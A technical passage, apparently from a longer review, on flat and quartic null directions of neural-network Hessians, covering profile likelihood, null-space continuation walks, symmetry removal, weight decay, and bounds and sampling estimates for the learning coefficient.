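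Raue and colleagues tested the method on a seven-parameter model of a cell signalling pathway and found four flat profiles. They plotted how the other parameters changed along each flat profile and found three products of parameters that stayed constant, because the data contained no absolute concentrations. In a neural network, the same plot could show which symmetry makes a profile flat, since rescaling a ReLU unit also keeps products of weights constant.

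A fifth parameter was practically non-identifiable, with no upper limit on its value, but the Hessian at the minimum gave it a finite upper limit of about 1.4. The opposite error also occurs. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) shows a practically non-identifiable parameter for which the Fisher information matrix gave a flat interval, wrongly suggesting that the parameter was structurally non-identifiable.

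A profile can also be flat near the minimum and rise farther away. *An easy and efficient approach for testing identifiability of parameters* (2017) gives this as the reason the two kinds are hard to tell apart in applications. The inactive ReLU units of the previous section behave this way.

### Errors in the readjustment

Each point of a profile requires a new optimisation. Raue and colleagues needed about 54 seconds per parameter for their seven-parameter model on a 1 GHz processor. In a separate test with up to 20 parameters, the total time for all profiles grew as the number of parameters to the power 1.56 or 1.78, depending on which quantities the data covered. If each profile has 20 points and each point takes 100 gradient evaluations, profiling the 405,880 directions that Kühn and Rosenow left uncomputed in their CIFAR-10 network would take about 800 million evaluations. A researcher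 can therefore profile only a selection.

The optimiser may also end up in the wrong minimum. Two of the profiles in the signalling model jumped to a different local minimum far from the best fit. Raue and colleagues recommend small steps, which make it easier to stay in the right valley when other local optima are nearby.

Stopping the optimiser too early makes a flat direction look quartic. Let L = ½h·(y − x²)² with h = 10⁻⁵, with x fixed at t and y starting at 0. After 1,000 gradient steps with learning rate 0.1, y has moved only 0.1% of the way to t², and the loss is still within 0.2% of its starting value, ½h·t⁴. A higher learning rate would be faster, but it may be unstable in a network that also has much larger eigenvalues. Newton's method, which uses the curvature to choose its steps, would reach the minimum in one step here.

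A perfect optimiser causes a different problem when the null space has several dimensions: it can hide quartic growth. For example, if x² + y⁴ has an unused third parameter z, the profile along the diagonal between y and z is zero for every t, because z can move by √2·t while y stays at zero. A typical null vector in the previous section's 1,000-dimensional null space mixes the flat directions with the quartic one, so its profile is also zero, although the loss grows as t⁴ along the straight line.

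The size of the correction u shows whether v itself is flat. When v is tangent to a smooth flat set, u shrinks as t² or faster, as s does for the hyperbola. When v is a mixture, u shrinks only in proportion to t. In the two-tanh network, u may not shrink at all. If the merged units start with output weights of 1 and 1 and their input weights are separated by a small amount, the loss along the valley grows as the fourth power of the separation. But changing the output weights to 2 and 0 makes the loss exactly zero, because the second unit then contributes nothing, and the size of this change does not depend on t. An optimiser that runs long enough can reach these weights and give a profile of zero for a quartic direction. Limiting the length of u, with a tighter limit as t shrinks, prevents this.

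One can count flat directions by fixing small displacements along several randomly chosen null directions at once, then readjusting the network in the remaining directions. If the minima form a smooth m-dimensional surface, readjustment can bring the loss back to zero with up to m displacements fixed, but generally not with m + 1. Wieland and colleagues mention a first step towards this, which is to compute profiles with two parameters fixed together to show how they depend on each other.

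### Predictor and corrector

The optimiser can start each new point on a profile from the previous one, so it only has to correct a small error. Raue and colleagues describe a direct step, which changes only the profiled parameter, and a progressive step, which also uses the gradient and the Hessian to predict how the other parameters should move. In the two-weight network at a = b = 1, suppose a moves to 1.1. A direct step leaves b at 1, which gives a loss of 0.01. A progressive step moves b to 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.0001. The optimiser then moves b to its exact value, 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909.

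Numerical analysts call this scheme continuation. It takes a predictor step along the tangent, then a corrector step back to the curve. It can also follow a valley without fixing any parameter if it recomputes the tangent at each new point. On the hyperbola, as with the rescaling of a ReLU unit, a step of size s along the symmetry generator multiplies the product ab by 1 − s². Without correction, ten steps of 0.1 raise the loss to 0.009, a hundred steps of 0.01 raise it to 0.0001, and a single step of 1 raises it to 1.

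Hessian Null Space Continuation, the method of Huang and colleagues, applies this scheme to whole networks. It starts from a trained network and uses half the behavioural loss, averaged over a fixed set of inputs, the probe set. Each iteration has these steps:

1. Find the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are at most a chosen fraction of the largest one. The fraction is between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³, depending on the experiment.
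2. Take a small step in the space they span, either in a random direction or in one that increases some chosen quantity.
3. Take a few gradient steps on the behavioural loss to restore the outputs.
4. If the loss still exceeds a ceiling, undo the step, shorten it and recompute the eigenvectors. The method also recomputes them on a regular schedule.

To steer the walk towards a goal, the method multiplies the component of the goal's gradient along each eigenvector by 1/(1 + h/μ), where μ is the eigenvalue threshold. This keeps the gradient almost unchanged in flat directions and shrinks it in sharp ones.

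In these tests, the loss depended strongly on the step size. With a step length of 0.3 on the recurrent network, a walk without restoring steps ended at 6.6 times the original task loss, and twelve restoring steps after each move still left it at 3.6 times. Taking smaller steps preserved the function better than correcting afterwards. When the steps were large and the method rarely or never recomputed the null space, the loss grew very large.

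The choice of loss also matters. Huang and colleagues compared walks meant to preserve the behavioural loss with walks meant to preserve the task loss, both along the flat direction in which the task loss rose fastest. After 300 steps, the task loss had grown about tenfold in the walks meant to preserve it, but had stayed within 10% of its starting value in the walks meant to preserve the behavioural loss. Training had left a small gradient in the task loss, which affected each step a hundred to a thousand times more than the curvature did.

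### Two long walks

After training, each of the recurrent network's eight possible memories (three binary signals) corresponds to a stable fixed point, a hidden state that stays the same as long as no input arrives. During random walks through the null space, the task loss stayed below 0.01, but a continuous region of hidden states with eight separate parts, one for each memory, replaced the fixed points. The hidden state kept drifting within its part, mostly in directions that do not affect the output. Networks along the walks still solved the task with accuracy above 0.999, but when input pulses were weaker than those in training, the network at the end of a walk lost accuracy before the original network did.

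The second walk started from the vision transformer, which classifies images. Huang and colleagues held its outputs fixed on 512 photographs of places and steered the network towards different internal representations. They compared these with the original representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that is 1 for equivalent representations. The weights changed by only 1.3% in norm, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images, fell by less than one percentage point. Yet the new representations were less similar to the original than those of seven other trained models, and even those of an untrained transformer. Random noise in the weights that lowered accuracy by the same amount left the CKA score above 0.98, so general degradation of the network does not explain the change.

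### What a long walk shows

A successful walk shows that a path of low loss joins two networks, but the path may not be exactly flat, because both the eigenvalue threshold and the loss ceiling allow small curvature. The random walks through the recurrent network used a threshold of 10⁻³, which counts 4,418 of the 4,611 directions as flat. A direction counted as flat can have an eigenvalue as large as 0.011, so a step of length 1, the initial step size in these walks, can raise the behavioural loss by 0.005 before the restoring steps. The loss ceiling of 0.01 is 200 times the task loss of 5·10⁻⁵ below which training stopped.

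The restoring steps cannot reveal such curvature either. Gradient descent is unstable if its learning rate exceeds 2/h₁, where h₁ is the largest eigenvalue, so one stable step removes at most a fraction 2h/h₁ of a displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h. Twelve steps undo at most 2.4% of the displacement when h/h₁ is at the threshold of 10⁻³, and at most 0.00024% when it is 10⁻⁷. The walk therefore drifts along these directions almost as freely as along exactly flat ones until it reaches the ceiling.

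Repeating the walk with a lower loss ceiling would help separate the cases. The table shows how far a walk can go from the minimum when the lowest loss at distance t is zero, t⁴ or 10⁻⁴·t².

| Lowest loss at distance t | Ceiling 10⁻⁴ | Ceiling 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit |
| t⁴ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁴·t² | 1 | 0.01 |

Lowering the ceiling by a factor of 10,000 makes the quartic walk 10 times shorter and the quadratic walk 100 times shorter. This works only if the steps are small compared with the distances in the table and the direction stays fixed, since a walk that can turn will follow the flattest route available.

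Huang and colleagues did not report this test, but they varied the threshold in steered walks on the recurrent network. The representation changed more slowly at stricter thresholds, and at 10⁻⁹ neither it nor the task loss changed. This suggests that the changes depended on directions with small positive curvature, because the steering formula preserves the gradient along exactly flat directions at any threshold. However, solving the formula's underlying equations inaccurately could have the same effect, and they are hardest to solve at strict thresholds. The 64 exact flat directions that the architecture guarantees cannot explain the new dynamics, because moving along them leaves every hidden state unchanged.

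In the transformer, at least 21 million directions are null on the probe set, and many of them may be exactly flat for those 512 images. But accuracy on other images changed, so the network's function changed too. Walks with larger probe sets preserved the function better. In a version with 512 labelled ImageNet images, walks that preserved all outputs kept 99.3% of the original predictions on those images after the CKA score had fallen by 0.6, while walks that preserved only the average cross-entropy loss kept 79.3%. Directions that are flat for the loss can change what the network predicts, because a lower loss on one image can offset an error on another.

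### Valleys that keep descending

A valley can also look flat because its floor slopes down very gently. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found such valleys in fully connected networks. In these valleys, two hidden units have nearly equal input weights and large output weights of opposite sign. As training continues, the input weights move closer together and the output weights grow without limit.

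Let 2q be the distance between the two input weight vectors, and D the difference between the output weights. As q shrinks, D grows so that the product g = q·D approaches a constant. The pair then works as a finite difference and approximates a derivative. Its joint output tends to

c·σ(z) + g·(Δ·x)·σ′(z),

where σ is the activation function, z the total input at the average of the two weight vectors, c the sum of the output weights and Δ the unit vector along which the input weights differ. The second term is a gated linear unit, a linear function of the input multiplied by a gate σ′(z). No pair of ordinary units with finite weights computes it exactly in general, and if the limit fits the data better than nearby finite weights, the minimum lies at infinity.

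The error of the finite difference is proportional to q², and so is the remaining loss. Along the floor of the valley,

L ≈ L∞ + C/D²,

with L∞ the limiting loss and C a positive constant. The slope with respect to D is −2C/D³ and the curvature is 6C/D⁴. For C = 1 and D = 100, the loss is 10⁻⁴ above its limit, the slope is −2·10⁻⁶ and the curvature is 6·10⁻⁸. By most stopping rules, training has converged at a flat minimum. If the other parameters keep up, gradient descent with small steps gives D⁴ ≈ 16Cτ, with τ the number of steps times the learning rate, so each doubling of D takes fifteen times as much training as all the training before it.

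Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 small networks from random starting weights, using differential-equation solvers that follow the gradient accurately. Channels appeared for every data set they tried, and more often when the target function was rough. The solvers never stopped inside a channel, but 1/q never rose above a few hundred. To move along the channels faster, they repeatedly halved q, kept c, g, Δ and the average input weights the same, and let the solver settle again. The loss kept falling in proportion to q², as the theory predicts. This supports a minimum at infinity but does not prove one in general, and the networks were far smaller than those used in practice.

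Ordinary optimisers stop much earlier. The largest Hessian eigenvalue grows as 1/q² along a channel, and gradient descent with learning rate η cannot go further once this eigenvalue reaches 2/η. The weights therefore stay finite, and the end point looks like a minimum that is flat in one direction and sharp in others.

Following the training loss profile on both sides can reveal the slope. In the example with D = 100, raising D to 110 lowers the loss by 1.7·10⁻⁵ and lowering D to 90 raises it by 2.3·10⁻⁵, whereas at a minimum of the training loss the profile could not fall on either side. The behavioural loss does not reveal the slope because its minimum is at the trained weights by definition. If g and the coefficient of the q² error are of order 1, the same change to D = 110 raises the behavioural loss by only about 3·10⁻¹⁰. Hessian Null Space Continuation would thus treat the channel as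 a flat direction, and the walk could lower the training loss undetected.

Weight decay creates a minimum in the channel. Adding the penalty β·(sum of squared weights) to the approximate formula, with c and the average input weights held fixed, gives a minimum at D⁴ = 2C/β, which is D ≈ 12 for C = 1 and β = 10⁻⁴. The profile there has curvature 8β = 8·10⁻⁴ when distance is measured in the two output weights, so the penalised loss has a small-curvature direction where the original loss had no minimum.

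## Removing symmetries and measuring again

If a null direction comes from a known symmetry, removing the symmetry should remove the null direction, and any zero eigenvalue that remains needs another explanation. One can remove a symmetry by calculation, which leaves the trained weights unchanged, or by changing the loss or the network, which moves the weights.

### Projecting out the generators

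At the trained weights, compute the generator of every known symmetry and place these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix. Let k be the rank of this matrix, that is, the number of independent generators. Let U be a matrix whose d − k columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning all directions perpendicular to the generators. The reduced Hessian is

UᵀHU.

At a critical point every generator is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, so the reduced Hessian has the same eigenvalues as H, with k zeros removed. Any remaining zeros belong to other null directions. In a large network, we can avoid building U by subtracting a vector's components along the generators before and after each multiplication by H.

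Projection also helps when training has not quite finished. At the point (2, 2) of the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², the Hessian has eigenvalues 22 and −6. The −6 is spurious curvature along the generator, and projecting the generator out leaves only 22. In larger networks, a nonzero gradient also couples the generators to other directions, which slightly shifts the remaining eigenvalues. The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids this coupling.

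The number of zero eigenvalues left after projection depends on which symmetries are projected out. A linear network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and three outputs has 460 weights and 400 null directions. Projecting out only the 20 rescaling generators leaves 440 eigenvalues, including 380 unexplained zeros. Also projecting out the 380 generators that mix hidden units leaves 60 eigenvalues, all positive. In Arjevani's network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units, projecting out the 200 rescalings leaves 10,000 of the 10,200 null directions. Projecting out more architectural symmetries would not remove these, because they are transverse to the symmetry orbits.

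### Treating equivalent weights as one point

Projection removes zero eigenvalues, but the others still depend on which of the equivalent weight settings training reached. In the two-weight network, the positive eigenvalue is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 1/10), and projecting out the generator changes neither value. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, propose a curvature measure that is the same at both points.

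They study networks with one hidden layer and one output, and treat all weight settings that permutations and rescalings connect as a single point. Mathematicians call the resulting space a quotient. Lengths in it come from the network's outputs. For a direction u in weight space and n training examples, the squared length is

g(u, u) = (1/n)·Σ (rate at which the output on example i changes along u)².

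This is zero along a symmetry direction, so such directions have no length in the quotient. The effective Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss in this space, measured in these lengths. At a critical point its eigenvalues are the stationary values of

uᵀHu / g(u, u)

over directions u that are not symmetry directions. Away from critical points the formula gains correction terms, because the space is curved. For (ab − 1)² with one example, the quotient has the single coordinate p = ab, the loss is (p − 1)², and the effective Hessian is 2 at (1, 1), at (10, 1/10) and also at (2, 2).

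Dong and Cheng use this to separate flatness that comes from symmetry from "intrinsic" flatness, meaning small curvature that remains in the quotient. But when a network fits its targets exactly and the loss is the mean squared error, uᵀHu equals 2·g(u, u) for every u, so the eigenvalues of the effective Hessian all equal 2. This limits its use for finding small curvature. For example, a model with outputs √2·x and √(2δ)·y on two examples, both with target 0, has mean squared error x² + δy². Its ordinary Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 2δ, but both eigenvalues of its effective Hessian are 2 for every positive δ. Dividing by the change in outputs removes the small curvature along y as well as the dependence on scale.

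The theory also excludes most quartic directions from the start. It applies to what Dong and Cheng call the regular set, where the only directions that leave the outputs unchanged to first order are symmetry directions. Vanishing units and units with equal incoming weights lie outside this set, and they are the usual source of quartic growth when a network fits exactly. Inside the set, a quartic direction requires imperfect fit and a coincidence. For example, a model with one parameter t, outputs t and t², and targets 0 and 1/2 has total squared error

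t² + (t² − 1/2)² = t⁴ + 1/4.

The outputs change at first order, so t = 0 is regular, yet the effective Hessian there is zero.

### A missing symmetry in the quadratic network

Dong and Cheng test the idea on networks that square each hidden unit's input,

f(x) = Σ aᵢ·(wᵢ·x)² = xᵀQx, with Q = Σ aᵢ·wᵢwᵢᵀ.

Multiplying a unit's input weights wᵢ by c > 0 and dividing its output weight aᵢ by c² leaves the network's function f unchanged. A network with this symmetry was trained to almost zero error, and equivalent copies were made by permuting and rescaling its units. The copies' Hessian spectra were compared with and without the directions generated by rescaling.

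Permuting the units barely changed the ordinary spectrum, while rescaling them visibly changed its small eigenvalues. Dong and Cheng describe the projected spectrum as invariant, which cannot hold for rescalings in general. A network with one unit, trained on the input x = 1 with target 1, has loss (aw² − 1)². At its minima, the eigenvalue left after projection is 2(w⁴ + 4/w²), which is 10 at w = 1 and 34 at w = 2. Only the number of zero eigenvalues has to be the same for all permuted and rescaled copies of a network.

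That number is also the harder one to explain, because this network has symmetries other than permutations and rescalings. Take two inputs and two units with a₁ = a₂ = 1, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). Rotating w₁ and w₂ into each other leaves Q = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ unchanged, and therefore f. The network has six parameters and Q has three independent entries, so with enough data the Hessian at an exact fit has three zeros. Projecting out the two rescalings leaves the zero that belongs to the rotation. If one output weight is negative, a hyperbolic rotation leaves f unchanged instead. With two or more units, no weight setting belongs to the regular set as the paper defines it, so the theory doesn't apply to the paper's own test case unless the symmetry group is enlarged. The paper's text does not report how many zeros remained after projection.

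They also computed the Hessian with the entries of Q as coordinates, which removes every redundancy, including any not listed. The Hessian was numerically identical for all the copies. It had to be, because the output is linear in Q and the loss is squared error, so the Hessian in these coordinates depends only on the inputs. Even networks computing different functions would have the same Hessian on the same inputs.

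For a second experiment they therefore switched to classification with a logistic loss, where this Hessian does depend on Q. Around a checkpoint in the middle of training, they compared several summaries of curvature with how quickly gradient descent lowered the loss. The trace of the Hessian in Q, its Frobenius norm and its smallest positive eigenvalue tracked the speed better than the ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue in weight space did. Because the experiment compares the size of the curvature in one space with its spread in the other, it gives little reason to prefer either space. It also doesn't show which eigenvalues are zero.

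Exactly flat directions can remain even after removing every symmetry. In a third experiment, Dong and Cheng used fewer examples than Q has independent entries, and training from different starting points gave different matrices Q that all nearly fit the data. With 10 inputs, Q has 55 independent entries, so 40 examples leave at least 15 null directions in Q. These directions come from missing data, and 15 more examples could remove them.

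### Breaking symmetries with a penalty

Adding β(a² + b²) to (ab − 1)² breaks the rescaling symmetry, because rescaling changes the size of the weights. For β < 1 the minimum has a = b = √(1 − β), or both weights negative. The second derivatives of the penalized loss are

The second derivatives are 2b² + 2β = 2 in a, 2a² + 2β = 2 in b, and 4ab − 2 = 2 − 4β for the mixed term.

The eigenvalues are therefore 4 − 4β along (1, 1) and 4β along (1, −1), where there was a zero before.

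Penalties do not remove every symmetry. Suppose a symmetry has a generator of the form g = Xw with a constant matrix X. At a minimum of the penalized loss, the generator identity and ∇L = −2βw together give

(H + 2βI)·g = 2β·(X + Xᵀ)·w,

where H is still the Hessian of the loss without the penalty. If X is symmetric, the right-hand side is 4β·g, the value found earlier for rescalings. If X is antisymmetric, the generator describes a rotation, the right-hand side is zero, and the direction stays exactly flat. The softmax shifts have a constant generator that H sends to zero, so the penalty gives them a curvature of 2β. A spectrum computed at several values of β could therefore separate these groups, provided that training converges each time.

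A network with one input, two hidden linear units and one output has both kinds of symmetry. Its loss is (a·b − 1)² + β(|a|² + |b|²), where a and b are now vectors with two entries. The minima a = b = √(1 − β)·(cos s, sin s) form a circle, which Ladewig and colleagues draw for the same network. The Hessian eigenvalues at each minimum are 4 − 4β, 4β, 4β and 0. Without the penalty, three eigenvalues would be zero. With it, only one is zero, and its eigenvector is tangent to the circle.

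They derive the whole spectrum for linear networks with one hidden layer that is at least as wide as both the input and the output, when the data satisfy an alignment condition. Uncorrelated inputs of unit variance are the simplest case. The formulas give the following eigenvalues for the network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and three outputs when β is small enough for it to learn all three outputs.

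| Change to the weights | Number | Eigenvalue of the penalized loss |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the network's function | 60 | set mainly by the data |
| Stretches the hidden units | 57 | 4β |
| Rotates the hidden units | 54 | 0 |
| First-layer weights from unused inputs to unused hidden directions | 289 | 2β |

The penalty removes 346 of the 400 zeros, but it also changes the solution, as the last row shows. The first weight matrix usually has rank 20 without a penalty. The penalty reduces it to rank 3, where most generators vanish. Only 111 of the 400 remain, 57 that stretch and 54 that rotate. The other 289 directions are flat without the penalty because moving along them doesn't change the output, not because of a symmetry generator. Projecting out all 400 directions counted from the architecture would be a mistake here, so k has to come from the trained weights.

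For a network with three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs, the same formulas give nine eigenvalues set by the data, six equal to 4β and three equal to zero. The paper's text has nine eigenvalues between zero and 4β, but its table is consistent with six, which is the number of independent entries in a symmetric 3×3 matrix.

A penalty can also create near-zero eigenvalues, as it did in the two-weight network when β was close to the target s. In the example from Ladewig and colleagues, the covariance between inputs and outputs has singular values 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, and the network doesn't learn any that are below β. At β = 0.31, the penalty is just large enough to prevent it from learning the smallest one, and the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 2·(0.31 − 0.30) = 0.02, compared with 4β = 1.24.

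### Networks built without symmetries

In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) changed the architecture instead. They designed two kinds of network meant to resemble ordinary ones and train with the usual optimizers, but in which different weights compute different functions.

In the first, W-Asymmetric networks, some entries of each weight matrix are random constants that training never changes, in a different pattern for each row. Two hidden units then cannot swap places, because their fixed weights would not match. For a version where the fixed weights are zero, Lim and colleagues prove that such patterns remove the permutation symmetries that come from the network's wiring. They believe, but have not proved, that the fixed weights also remove rescaling. For ReLU units this requires a nonzero fixed weight, since multiplying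 a row by c leaves its zeros at zero.

In the second version, σ-Asymmetric networks, all weights are trainable and the activation function changes. For a vector z of inputs to a layer's units, it is

σ(z) = η(Fz) ⊙ z,

where F is a fixed random matrix, η is the sigmoid function, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each unit's output now depends on the inputs of the others, so permuting or rescaling units changes the result. Lim and colleagues prove that this function has neither the permutation nor the rescaling property that ordinary activations pass on to the weights.

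The size of the fixed weights matters. Lim and colleagues found that they had to be much larger than typical starting weights, for example with a standard deviation of 1 instead of about 0.03. A network with one ReLU unit shows why. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = a·ReLU(w·x₁ + κ·x₂),

with κ fixed, two examples (1, 1) and (1, −1), and an exact fit at a = w = 1. For κ = 0, the Hessian of the mean squared error has a zero eigenvalue from rescaling. For small κ, this eigenvalue becomes about κ², which is 0.0009 at κ = 0.03. At κ = 0.5 it is 0.23. Small fixed weights therefore turn an exactly flat direction into a small-curvature direction, much as a slight nonlinearity does to the symmetries of a linear network.

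Their experiments mostly concern the loss landscape between distant points. They trained pairs of networks independently and measured the barrier, meaning the test loss halfway between the two networks' weights minus the two networks' average loss. For a wide convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the barrier was 2.64 for ordinary networks and 0.51 after an algorithm had permuted one network's units to match the other's. It was 1.49 for σ-Asymmetric networks and 0.03 for W-Asymmetric ones. They also followed the training loss along the straight line from starting weights to trained weights. It decreased steadily for 26% of 300 ordinary networks, 87% of the σ-Asymmetric ones and all 300 W-Asymmetric ones.

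These effects are large, but they do not show that any null direction disappeared. The paper's main text reports neither the rank nor the spectrum of the Hessian. Permutations are discrete, so removing them can lower barriers without changing the Hessian's null space. The σ-Asymmetric networks, which provably remove the rescaling symmetry, had higher barriers than the other design. Barrier height is therefore a poor proxy for the number of continuous symmetries.

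Comparing Hessians would require an exact count of the null directions. In the CIFAR-10 network of Kühn and Rosenow, removing all the rescalings would lower that count by only 0.06% of the number of parameters, too small a change to see in a plot of the spectrum. Arjevani's comparison of a ReLU and a GELU classifier is closer to what the question requires, since it examined the zero eigenvalues themselves. But it used the same weights for both networks, so the weights were not guaranteed to be a minimum for the GELU version.

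A network modified to remove symmetries converges to a different solution when trained. Lim and colleagues note that their asymmetric networks can overfit less and take longer to train. If such a network had fewer null directions than an ordinary one, the difference could come from the missing symmetries or from a solution with fewer inactive or merged units.

One can avoid this by freezing one nonzero incoming weight of each ReLU unit at its trained value after training, then computing the Hessian of the remaining parameters. Any nearby network can be rescaled to return the frozen weights to their trained values without changing its function, so freezing removes the rescaling directions without losing any nearby functions. The choice of weights doesn't affect the number of zero eigenvalues left, but it does affect the other eigenvalues. In the two-weight network at (a, b) = (10, 1/10), freezing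 a leaves a curvature of 200 and freezing b leaves 0.02, so a poor choice can make an ordinary direction look nearly flat.

### Zeros that survive

The two-tanh network can test whether removal separates the kinds of null direction. Put an extra weight b in front of it, so that

f(x) = b·(a₁·tanh(w₁x) + a₂·tanh(w₂x)),

and let the units merge at an exact fit, with b = a₁ = a₂ = w₁ = w₂ = 1 and inputs x = 1, 2, 3. The network has one architectural symmetry that is continuous, which multiplies b by c and divides a₁ and a₂ by c. The Hessian has rank 2, so three of the five directions are null.

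| Null direction | Growth of the loss | After projecting out the generator or freezing b | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling b against a₁ and a₂ | exactly flat | gone | 4β |
| Moving output weight between the units | exactly flat | zero | positive, proportional to β |
| Separating the input weights | fourth power | zero | positive, proportional to β |

Projecting out the rescaling direction accounts for one of the Hessian's three zero eigenvalues. Of the two remaining directions, one is exactly flat and the other is quartic, but the reduced Hessian doesn't distinguish them because its eigenvalue is zero for both. The learning coefficient λ is 5/4 with or without the rescaling direction. Weight decay of strength β makes all three zero eigenvalues positive, so an eigenvalue that grows in proportion to β isn't evidence of a symmetry. Its exact value is slightly better evidence,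 because a rescaling symmetry always gives 4β.

Removing symmetries gives a definite answer in one case, when projecting out k independent generators at a minimum leaves only positive eigenvalues. Every null direction was then tangent to a set of equivalent weights, the nearby minima form a smooth surface of dimension k, there is no quartic growth, and λ = (d − k)/2. Dong and Cheng prove the corresponding statement for their quotient, that such a point is a strict minimum apart from its equivalent copies. This condition is hard to meet in practice because all d − k remaining eigenvalues must be clearly above the rounding error.

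## Comparing Hessian rank with the learning coefficient

The learning coefficient λ can separate the exactly flat direction of the two-tanh network from the quartic one, which removing symmetries cannot do. The quartic direction adds 1/4 to λ and the flat one adds nothing. The r positive eigenvalues of the Hessian contribute r/2, so in principle one can compute r, estimate λ and subtract r/2 to get the contribution of the null directions.

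### Bounds on λ from the rank

For an analytic loss with d parameters and Hessian rank r at the minimum,

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove the lower bound for every local minimum. Let u stand for the r coordinates along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, and v for the other d − r. If we measure u from its best value for each v and stretch the coordinates suitably, the excess loss becomes

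|u|² + R(v),

where R is the reduced loss from the section on quartic directions. Since R is never negative, every point with excess loss below ε has |u| < √ε. These points fill a volume of at most a constant times ε^(r/2), so λ can't be smaller than r/2.

For the upper bound, go back to the original eigenvector coordinates and look for a box that fits inside the low-loss region. Let each coordinate in u range over a width of order √ε and each coordinate in v over a width of order ε^(1/4). The terms of the Taylor expansion then have these sizes in the box:

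| Term | Size |
|---|---|
| u² | ε |
| u·v² | ε |
| v⁴ | ε |
| u²·v and u·v³ | ε^(5/4) |
| u³ | ε^(3/2) |

A v³ term cannot occur at a minimum, and the remaining terms are at most of order ε, so the excess loss in the box is at most Cε for some constant C. The low-loss region therefore contains the box, whose volume is proportional to ε^(r/2 + (d−r)/4), so λ is at most r/2 + (d−r)/4.

The lower end, λ = r/2, is the case described earlier in which every null direction is exactly flat. If the loss grows as the fourth power along every null direction, even after the other parameters readjust, λ is at the upper end. But λ can also be at the upper end without quartic growth in every null direction, as it is for the loss x²y².

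| Minimum | d | r | Lower end | λ | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two merged tanh units | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5/4 | 3/2 |
| Second tanh unit with a₂ = 0, w₂ = w | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5/4 | 3/2 |
| Second tanh unit with a₂ = w₂ = 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| Second tanh unit with a₂ = 0, other w₂ | 4 | 3 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 7/4 |
| x²y² at the origin | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For the merged units, λ lies halfway between the bounds because one null direction is flat and the other quartic. If every null direction were either flat or quartic and they did not interact, the number of quartic ones would be 4·(λ − r/2), which correctly gives one here. The formula also gives one for the second row, even though the reduced loss there, a₂²u⁴, is exactly flat along both coordinate axes. At the origin of x²y² it gives two quartic directions, although two lines of minima cross there. Sixth-power growth causes another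 ambiguity, since three such directions add 3·(1/6) = 1/2 to λ, the same as two quartic directions and a flat one.

Muta and Imaizumi work through a larger case, a linear network with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs, whose target has rank one. One hidden unit is enough to produce the target, and the other can be idle in three ways.

| Idle unit | r | r/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights zero, outgoing weights not | 14 | 7 | 7 |
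| Outgoing weights zero, incoming weights not | 21 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| All weights zero | 12 | 6 | 7 |

In the last row the reduced loss behaves like |a|²·|b|², where a has nine entries (outgoing weights) and b has two (incoming weights). The loss is zero wherever b = 0, and near that set it rises quadratically in the two entries of b, which adds 2·(1/2) = 1 to λ. The formula 4·(λ − r/2) would give four quartic directions, but changing a alone or b alone leaves the loss at exactly zero, so λ − r/2 does not give the number of quartic directions.

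The upper bound can fail for ReLU networks. When two ReLU units are merged and the inputs are evenly spread, the loss grows as the cube of the distance along a null direction of the Hessian. This direction adds 1/3 to λ, more than the 1/4 the bound allows.

Muta and Imaizumi also use λ to bound how many different loss functions the network can produce near a global minimum w₀. Within a distance δ of w₀, the number of balls of radius τ needed to cover these functions is at most

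(1 + 2L/(τ − Cδ²))^(2λ), for τ > Cδ²,

where C and L are constants. Their proof first obtains this bound with r as the exponent and then replaces r by the larger number 2λ. It also ignores changes smaller than about Cδ², which is how much the null directions can change the loss on a single example. The theorem therefore supports the rank as a measure of complexity at least as much as it supports λ. A bound on the test loss follows, with a complexity term of 96·√(2λLB/n) for n examples and a loss of at most B. For λ = 7 and L = B = 1, a million examples still leave this term at 0.36.

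### Estimating λ by sampling

For an ordinary trained network, researchers can only estimate λ. Suppose the volume of weights with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, and draw weights at random with a probability density proportional to exp(−s·E), where E is their excess loss and s is a large number. The excess loss of the samples then has a density proportional to

E^(λ−1)·exp(−s·E),

which is a gamma distribution with mean λ/s. Multiplying the average excess loss by s therefore gives λ.

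Lau and colleagues turn this into an estimator for networks trained on n examples. They set s = nβ, where β is an inverse temperature (not the weight-decay strength of earlier sections), and use β = 1/ln n, a choice that goes back to a theorem of Watanabe. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ·(average training loss of the samples − training loss at w*).

The samples have a density proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − ½γ·|w − w*|²),

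where L is the training loss. The second term, with localisation strength γ, keeps the samples near w*, because otherwise they could wander off to other minima. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimate still converges to λ under suitable conditions on γ, but have not proved it.

To draw the samples, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the weights by

−(η/2)·(nβ·∇L(w) + γ·(w − w*)) + noise,

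where η is the step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance η in every coordinate. They compute the gradient on a small batch of examples, so a step costs about as much as a training step. They discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.

If the multiplicity m is larger than 1, the estimate converges slowly. For x²y² on the square from the first section, with n = 10⁶ and so nβ ≈ 72,400, the estimate is 0.42 instead of 0.5, even with perfect sampling and no localisation term.

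### The bias from small curvature

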